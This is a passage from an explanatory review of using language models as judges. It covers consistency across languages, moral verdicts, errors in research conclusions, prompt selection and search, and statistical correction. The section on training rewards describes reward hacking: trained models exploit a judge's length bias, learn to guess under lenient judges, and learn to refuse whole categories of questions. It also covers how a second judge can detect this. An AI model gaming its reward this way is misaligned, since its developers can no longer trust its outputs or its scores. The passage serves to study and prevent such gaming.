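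A developer might not want a model to judge exactly as people do. Sauter and Schirmer describe three possible aims: refusing to judge moral dilemmas, applying rules consistently, or weighing circumstances as people do. People in the survey were more willing to break a rule for someone close to them. A model that gives personal advice might reasonably show the same partiality, but one that judges whether employees broke a company's rules probably shouldn't.

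## Does the language of the prompt change the judgment?

A developer who uses a language model to grade Basque answers can write the instructions in Basque or English, and can request the reply, and any reasoning before it, in either language. The instructions, the answer being graded and the reply may therefore be in different languages.

The languages of the instruction, the answer and the judge's reasoning could each affect the verdict. Developers train models mostly on English text, so a judge may miss errors in a Basque answer that it would catch in an English one. Translating the instruction can change the meaning of a criterion. For example, "fair" on an English grading scale means "acceptable", but a translator could take it to mean "just". Translation can also change the tone, since a translator into Japanese has to choose how polite the verbs should be. The judge may reason less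 well in a language it handles badly. The language may also affect which values the judge applies. Most Hindi text comes from people in India, so a Hindi prompt could have an effect similar to telling the judge to answer as someone from India.

### The same answers in several languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They used five judges, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. Their five datasets covered 25 languages in total, and each dataset contained the same items in all of its languages. The instructions were always in English and named the item's language. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater.

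They report an average kappa of about 0.3, although the figures in their main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Kappa can make the judges look less consistent than they were, because it discounts the agreement expected by chance. Every item was a correct reference answer, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and its verdicts in two languages would agree most of the time by chance.

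GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a passage, with a kappa of only 0.14. Chance agreement is 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955, so the actual agreement between two languages must have been about

0.955 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.955) = 0.961

or 96%. The highest kappa in the study, 0.54, came from GPT-4o on summaries. It accepted 65.6% of them, and the same calculation gives an agreement of only 79%. Mehrabi and colleagues also found kappas near zero on reference answers despite high raw agreement.

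But some of the inconsistency was serious. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 64% of the correct solutions to math problems, with a kappa of 0.10. By the same calculation, it gave the same verdict in two languages only 59% of the time. Verdicts on European languages generally matched the English verdicts better than verdicts on languages such as Telugu did. Neither larger size nor Aya's multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised its kappa on the passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32, but the gain almost disappeared when the prompt contained a more detailed rubric.

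A more consistent judge isn't always more accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one method raised a judge's accuracy on a set of multilingual exam questions from 56.2% to 58.5% but lowered its consistency (kappa) from 0.55 to 0.50.

### Switching between English and Chinese

Items that include bad answers give a better test. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs of responses in which one response objectively followed the user's instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini translated each request and both responses into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared every pair in both orders, with an instruction not to favor any language.

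| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Verdicts changed, Chinese | Verdicts changed, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Most of the changes were for the worse. GPT-4.1 mini switched between right and wrong on 14.1% of the Chinese comparisons. Its accuracy fell by 6.2 points, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 10% of them and from wrong to right on about 4%.

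When Yin had the judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they declared a tie 82% to 98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so a simple preference for English text isn't the explanation. More likely, the judges check answers less carefully or less competently in Chinese.

Some of the verdicts may have changed for reasons other than language. Yin ran the judges at temperature zero but didn't repeat identical prompts, so we don't know how often verdicts would change on a rerun. The translations may also have fixed or introduced errors. An automatic check flagged 19 suspicious items, and no bilingual person checked the rest. Without the flagged items, the share of changed verdicts was still 9.1% to 13.8%. For comparison, swapping the order of the two responses changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixture.

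### English instructions for items in other languages

These tests changed the language of the item. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, also varied the language of the instructions. They trained small judges to grade Spanish and Basque answers, with the rubric in English or in the answer's language. On items similar to the training data, the judges did better with an English rubric. When the test rubric was in English, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained with translated rubrics.

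That result may not hold for agreement with human scores, because GPT-4o had written the answers to fit each score. On a second set of items, which people had scored, the correlations differed only marginally and all the trained judges did poorly. These judges had also just been trained to use a particular kind of rubric, unlike an ordinary prompted judge.

In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) separated the language of the instructions from the language of the reasoning. English for both worked best on average. Translated instructions with English reasoning did almost as well, especially in larger models, and reasoning in the item's language gave the worst results. The quality of that reasoning may explain the poor results. Native speakers of 12 languages rated Qwen3 14B's reasoning in their languages at only 2.06 out of 3 for factual correctness. After multilingual training, the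 same model scored 2.78, and its judgments improved most when it reasoned in the item's language.

The October 2026 study of 27 languages by Mehrabi and colleagues shows why one rule may not suit every judge. The table gives the average change in score, on a 1-to-5 scale, when they translated the instructions. It also gives correlations with human ratings of translations involving African languages.

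| Judge | Change in score | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.326 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.335 | 0.356 |

Three of the four judges agreed better with people when the instructions were translated, but Aya's agreement fell by more than any other judge's rose. Average agreement was almost equal, at 0.366 with English instructions and 0.361 with translated ones. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, even though most of the texts were human-written references that deserved high scores.

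Gemma's gain of 0.83 may have little to do with language. With the basic English prompt, it scored reference answers to questions 2.29 on average, far below the other judges, and other changes to the prompt also raised its scores to normal levels. Poor translations could have worsened the other judges' results. Mehrabi and colleagues list checks of the prompts in French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian, but not in any of the African languages in the human comparison.

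Having the judges translate the item into English before grading it worked badly here. All but Aya had their lowest correlation in this comparison, between 0.25 and 0.33. *M-GATE* (2026) reports better results with judges that saw only text already translated back into English. The average of three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people, and agreement was no weaker for languages with little training data. *M-GATE* compares this with a correlation of about 0.71 between individual people, but averages are less noisy than individual ratings. If three people correlate at 0.71, their average has a reliability of 3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88, so a perfect judge could correlate with that average at about √0.88 = 0.94. A judge that sees only English can't detect awkward grammar in the original language.

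For grading, English instructions are therefore a sensible starting point, especially if nobody can check a translation. The evidence for reasoning in English is somewhat stronger, at least for models without special training. But these are average results, and the effects can be opposite for different judges, so a developer should compare both versions of the prompt on items that speakers of the language have rated.

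### Moral verdicts in six languages

A judge that rejects a correct math solution in Telugu is wrong, but if its moral verdicts differ between Telugu and other languages, the difference may reflect a real disagreement between speakers of those languages.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to 13 open models in six languages, with the instructions and the dilemma in the same language. For one dataset, UniMoral, people had judged the dilemmas separately in each language. The table shows how well the models matched the majority human verdict, measured by weighted F1, which counts both missed and mistaken labels and is 1 for a perfect match.

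| Language | Match with people's verdicts in that language |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the models had adapted equally well to each community, these figures should have been similar. The low score in Hindi suggests that the models' Hindi verdicts often don't reflect the views of the Hindi speakers in the dataset.

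The score may be this low for a simpler reason than foreign values. The models could be defaulting to one answer in Hindi or replying in a form the program can't read. When there are two possible answers and people's verdicts are evenly split between them, a model that always gives the same answer has a weighted F1 of about 0.33. Disagreement among the Hindi speakers would also lower the score, because a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was.

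Another dataset, CMoralEval, tests adaptation more directly because it uses one set of human verdicts for every language. Chinese annotators judged the original dilemmas, which Farid and colleagues then translated into the other five languages. Asking in Chinese brought the models no closer to the Chinese annotators' verdicts. Agreement was highest in Russian (0.51), and slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

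The models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts did. When another model classified the explanations of Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning about consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. This could mean that the models apply similar principles less reliably in some languages, though written explanations may not show what determined a verdict.

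Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of one model, OLMo 2, for phrases from the models' responses. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the response. A search for identical phrases naturally finds text in the same language, so this result doesn't show that a language activates local values.

### Judging values in 14 languages

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the persona study) tested whether models could recognize inappropriate values in 4,750 answers to questions about public issues. In each language, two native speakers labeled the answers and a third settled disagreements. The ten leading models were right 69% to 76% of the time when the prompt only defined the task, and 74% to 83% when it included the annotators' checklist.

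With the short prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 56.7% in Chinese to 83.1% in Spanish. The questions differed between languages, so some of this gap could come from harder questions. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because Seed-2.0-Pro, a Chinese model, did best in Chinese, at 80.7%. The checklist reduced the gap between the two models in Chinese from 24 points to 5. Much of that gap may therefore have come from the standard each model applied, and the prompt could supply the annotators' standard.

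The checklist also made GPT-5.2 much stricter. It caught 94.9% of the inappropriate answers, up from 57.5%, but accepted only 36.9% of the appropriate ones, down from 92.3%. The human labels used as the reference may not match what most speakers of a language would say, because the annotators followed detailed rules and reviewed some labels again after these conflicted with the judgments of several models, including GPT-5.2.

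### Is a different verdict an error?

Comparing a model only with itself can't show whether a change in its verdicts between languages is an improvement. Suppose 70% of English speakers and 40% of Hindi speakers consider an act permissible, and a model accepts it 70% of the time in English. If the model also accepts it 70% of the time in Hindi, it is consistent but misrepresents Hindi speakers. If it accepts the act 40% of the time in Hindi, it may have adapted to them. If it accepts the act 90% of the time in Hindi, the change of language has moved it further from both groups' views.

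To tell these cases apart, researchers need speakers of each language to judge the same dilemmas, with enough people per dilemma to measure disagreement within each group. Bilingual reviewers should check that the translations preserve the facts and the force of words such as "should". Researchers also need to repeat identical prompts and try several wordings within each language, since a translation is also a rewording. If the model's judgments are closer to those of Hindi speakers when the prompts are in Hindi than when they are in English, and the difference is larger than the effect of ordinary rewording, the model has probably adapted.

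Such data are scarce even for ordinary grading. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little data. Of these, 23 compared the model's judgments with human judgments or known labels in at least one language, but some of these checks were partial. For example, one paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey recommends reporting who the human raters were and how well they knew the language, because raters unfamiliar with a dialect can also misjudge it.

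There is little evidence on how English instructions affect models' verdicts on moral dilemmas written in other languages. Farid and colleagues changed the language of the instructions and the dilemma together, so either could have caused the different verdicts. A study could separate the two by giving models the same Hindi dilemmas with English and Hindi instructions, then comparing both sets of verdicts with those of the same Hindi speakers.

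## How should a judging prompt be chosen and checked?

The choice of a judging prompt matters most when people draw conclusions from thousands of verdicts or use them to train another model.

### Wrong conclusions from reasonable prompts

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text, then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often such labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labeling tasks from earlier research and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the results with those from human labels.

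Each hypothesis was about a difference between two groups of texts. The models' labels could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference, or reverse its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

For GPT-4o, this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. For the smallest models it is about 50%.

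Baumann and colleagues call these errors "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The errors can happen by accident, but a researcher could also produce them on purpose. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. This figure depends partly on the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 chances, and if each had an independent false positive rate of only 5%, at least one would succeed 99% of the time:

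1 − 0.95⁹⁰ = 0.99

With only the seven best models, a false positive was still available for 69.7% of these hypotheses.

It is unclear how much of the risk comes from the prompt. Baumann and colleagues report that all the factors they analyzed together explained only 15% of the variation, and that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of that explained part. But the only prompt choices they analyzed were whether the prompt had examples and how detailed it was. They also controlled for the accuracy of the labels, so if a better prompt prevented errors by making the labels more accurate, the analysis would attribute the improvement to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

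Wrong conclusions were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, the threshold for significance. Some of these are hardly errors, since p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 lead to opposite conclusions from almost the same evidence.

### When verdicts become training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a request, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

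score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose one answer deserves a score of 7 and another deserves a 6, but the judge adds two points to the second because it is longer. Training will favor the second answer, and the model will start to write longer ones. Random errors in the scores tend to average out over many responses, but a bias toward length doesn't because it consistently favors longer answers.

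A bias that adds the same amount to every response's score does no harm if training only compares responses to the same request. But with yes/no verdicts, a lenient judge may accept all the responses, and the model being trained then learns nothing from comparing them.

A lenient judge can also teach a model to guess. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At its default threshold, one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Guessing earned more on average than saying "I don't know", so the models learned to answer nearly every question. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with an answer key instead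 of the judge.

The specific wrong answers that a judge had rewarded mostly didn't carry over to new questions, but the effect of rejecting answers across a whole category did. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama could answer correctly. In one test, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on these twelve answers by hand and left the others alone. On new questions about former capitals that it could name before training, the model refused 5% of the time when they had accepted all twelve answers and 90% when they had rejected them. Its overall refusal rate was 6% to 8% in both cases, so a developer who monitored only that rate would have missed the problem.

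Yue and Vance made judges stricter by requiring a higher probability that an answer was correct. An instruction to "be strict" might have a similar effect, but they didn't test one. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), which used a judge's scores to tune prompts for models that answer legal questions, found another disadvantage of strict judges. Prompts tuned with a strict judge became narrow and tied to particular cases, while those tuned with a lenient judge worked better when the judge changed.

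Few studies isolate the effect of the judging prompt on the trained model, and most change the judge instead. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges used the same rubric to train copies of one model. The model scored 0.257 on health questions before training, and the copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, so the gain from the best judge was about twice the gain from the worst. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, and the model trained on its verdicts reached the length limit more often.

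Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, came closest to isolating the effect of the prompt. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, changing only how the judge gave its verdicts. A larger model then graded the results.

| Judging prompt | Result in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
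| Verdict first, then a critique | Best of three options in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one request instead of one at a time | Better in 6 of 16 |

The first result is weak, because a fair coin would land on heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time. Ratings had a clearer advantage with the larger judge, doing better in seven of eight comparisons. Yet this judge's ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true/false verdicts did. Ratings may have helped because they produced fewer ties between responses, which gave the model more to learn from.

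Choosing the prompt whose judgments best match people's, as the RLAIF researchers did before training, might therefore not produce the best trained model. But Zhang and colleagues used other language models for both the reference labels and the final grades, so people might prefer different trained models. None of these studies changed only the wording, tone or role in a judging prompt and then had people rate the models trained on the resulting judgments.

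Developers can check for bias during training by grading the same responses with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a stronger model from another family. If one judge is just stricter, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the model being trained is learning to exploit the training judge. The second judge needs checking too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of judges that agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

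### Testing a prompt step by step

Suppose a developer wants a judge to accept or reject answers to household questions. The evidence so far suggests this procedure:

1. Name the human reference, for example three home economics teachers deciding whether an answer is safe and useful.
2. Have each teacher label the same 300 answers independently, and measure how often they agree. Review the early labels at the end, because people's criteria drift as they grade.
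3. Put 150 answers aside at random and don't look at them while choosing a prompt.
4. Write several prompts. Some should differ only in wording, others in criteria, examples or output format.
5. Run each prompt at least twice to measure repeat noise. Then reverse the order of the options, and ask the question in its opposite form.
6. Compare the verdicts with the teachers' labels. Report agreement, bias and leniency, both overall and for important groups of items, such as food safety questions.
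7. Choose a prompt and freeze it, together with the model version, the settings and the program that reads the replies. Test it once on the 150 unseen answers.
8. Test it again when the model, the kind of question or the teachers' standard changes.

Steps 5 and 6 measure different things. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of responses exactly the same score in three runs, but its scores correlated with people's at only 0.275. They were also an average of 23 points too high on a scale from 0 to 100.

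Each group in step 6 needs enough items to measure agreement precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of a group's items, the standard error is 4 points with 100 items and 7 points with 30. A developer who can't afford more labels can still look through the rejected answers for each type of question. Yue and Vance recommend doing this before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently. If the judge rejects most answers to one type of question, the trained model will probably stop answering that type.

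Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on one prompt.

### Why the best of 20 prompts looks too good

Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each would agree with people on 80% of a very large set of items. With only 100 labeled items, the standard error of each estimate is

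√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 80% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.8 standard errors too high on average, so the winning prompt will appear to agree with people about 87% of the time. On new items, it will agree 80% of the time, like the others.

The excess is smaller in practice because developers test all the prompts on the same items. Two similar prompts give the same verdict on most items, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between the estimates is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to between 3 and 4 points, which could still be larger than the real difference between two good prompts.

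The held-out items in step 3 solve this problem because they played no part in choosing the winning prompt. But they only work once. If the developer edits the prompt after a disappointing result and retests it on the same items, those items have become part of the selection.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 repositories until its scores matched the reference scores for 80% of them. Across all 54 repositories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If it still matched 80% of the original 15, it matched 41% of the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers had rated the first 15 repositories and a language model had rated the rest.

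A held-out set can also be too small to be useful. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 human-labeled samples to improve a judge and 10 others to test it. Alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but 10 samples are too few to show whether the gain would hold on other samples.

### Automatic prompt search

Developers can have software write and test the prompts. Most methods repeat the same steps:

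1. Run the current prompt on items that people have scored.
2. Give a second language model the items on which the judge and people disagreed.
3. Have this model propose new instructions, criteria or examples.
4. Score the candidates against human labels and keep the best.

*PromptOps* compared several ways to search for a better judging prompt. Rubric Synthesis writes twelve new rubrics in each round, six from scratch and six by revising the current one, then keeps the best rubric among these and the original. GEPA revises prompts based on their errors and keeps candidates that do well on different groups of items, even if their average scores are lower. SIMBA adds a rule or changes the examples at each step. Other methods search only for a good set of examples.

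The researchers tested the methods on online shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge scored 500 conversation turns in sequence, and the search could use only the human scores for turns it had already seen. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high and low scores. The table shows how much each method reduced the average error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge, compared with keeping the original prompt. A negative number means the error grew.

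| Search method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| GEPA | 53% | 1% | 16% |
| GEPA, then a search for examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| Search for examples only | 11% | 5% | 11% |

Before the change, three of the four methods cut the error by more than half. Just after the change, the rubric that had looked best did worse than the original prompt. The search may have fitted the rubric to the earlier mix of scores. For example, if most of the earlier items deserved a low score, a rubric that made the judge harsher would have looked like an improvement.

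The reversal is also partly due to the original prompt, which happened to suit the new items better. The median errors imply that its error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 points when the mix changed, while the Rubric Synthesis prompt's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The ranking also changed with the judge, and SIMBA did best overall with Gemma 4, an open model.

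The researchers also tried starting a new search whenever the recent error was too high. With Rubric Synthesis, this gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule. But the test assumed that human scores arrived immediately for every item, and a developer with those scores would have little need for a judge. The developer could instead have people score a small random sample each week and use those scores to decide when to retest.

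A search can also select a bad prompt because of a fault in the scoring program. In an early version of the system that Wahi describes, the search replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then replied in a form the program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. Counting unreadable replies as failures would have prevented this.

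Longer searches for a better prompt don't necessarily help. In later tests, Wahi revised the instructions four times, with changes such as tighter definitions and limits on the scores of faulty code, but agreement never rose above its starting value of 46.3%. Asking for reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that changing the output structure works better than refining the rubric, but the gain was five repositories out of 54, or three compared with the original prompt.

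### Averaging, correcting and asking people

A developer can average the verdicts from several prompts instead of looking for the best one. This avoids choosing a prompt that did best by luck, and it partly cancels the quirks of each wording. Averaging verdicts from different models can help more. In tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, three models together had about a third less bias than one.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Yue and Vance found that when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Training with a majority vote of five strict judges still made the two models refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

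If the aim is to estimate an average rather than to judge each item, a small human sample can correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 comments and calls 30% of them toxic. People label a random 200 of these and call 26% toxic, while the judge calls 32% of the same 200 toxic. The judge's figure is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

30% + (26% − 32%) = 24%

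The correction also adds uncertainty because it comes from only 200 comments. If the judge wrongly flagged 16 of them and missed 4, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.2 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 26% with a standard error of 3.1 points. Using the judge therefore makes the estimate more precise, but only because the judge agrees with people on 90% of the sample. If it had the same bias but agreed with them on less than about 80%, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the one from human labels alone.

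Baumann and colleagues tested two more advanced corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Both combine judge and human labels in a statistical analysis, and the second also estimates how much weight to give the judge. Simply replacing some of the judge's labels with human ones left false positive rates of 30% to 38%. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to about the intended 5%.

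Correcting the model's labels raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels often worked just as well. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. A researcher who can collect 1,000 human labels may not need a model judge to test a simple hypothesis. Researchers still need a judge if they want a verdict on each of 100,000 items, and a corrected average won't show which of those verdicts are wrong.

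For individual verdicts, the developer can send uncertain items to people. An item may be uncertain if two labels have nearly equal probabilities or if different prompts produce different verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of the 2,000 most uncertain items and 95% of the other 8,000, or 90% overall. If people decide the 2,000 uncertain items and we count their decisions as correct, accuracy rises to 96%. The remaining 400 errors are all among the 8,000 less uncertain items, which people did not review.

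Besides the judge's uncertain verdicts, people should check a random sample of its confident ones. They can use this sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong when it is confident. If they checked only the uncertain verdicts, the judge would look less accurate than it is.

### Item response theory as a diagnostic

A change in a judge's scores can come from the prompt or from differences between the items. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to separate the two. In an exam, it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Choi and colleagues use it to estimate the quality of each text, θ, and how a judge turns quality into scores under each wording of the prompt:

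P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α describes how sharply the judge separates texts above and below that point. For example, if a text has a quality of 1, the judge has α = 2, and the prompt's wording puts β for a score of 4 at 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. A wording that makes the judge stricter by raising β to 1.5 lowers that chance to 27%.

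Choi and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and versions of it with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They calculated two main figures. The first measures how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score varies between wordings, and should be below 0.10. The second, reliability, is the share of variation in the quality estimates that isn't due to uncertainty in those estimates, and should be above 0.7.

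No judge passed both tests on every quality. When judging the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o had a variation of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.60, but both had reliabilities of about 0.9. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini's problem was the prompt. When judges gave yes/no verdicts on whether a reply was understandable, all seven had reliabilities below 0.55, so rewording the prompt probably wouldn't help much.

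The suggested remedies are less certain. Choi and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning make judges less sensitive to wording. When the models judged how natural replies were, using both remedies lowered GPT-4o's variation from 0.28 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.11 to 0.47. Each prompt had only four wordings, so such figures can change a lot by chance.

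The first figure can also fail to show a change in leniency. If a new wording moves every boundary by the same amount, many scores will change, but texts with the same score may be about as varied as before. The developer would see the change by comparing the boundaries or the average scores under the two wordings.

Like signed bias, their main measure of human alignment can be zero even if the judge ranks the texts backwards, because it compares the overall distributions of estimated quality instead of the estimates for each text.
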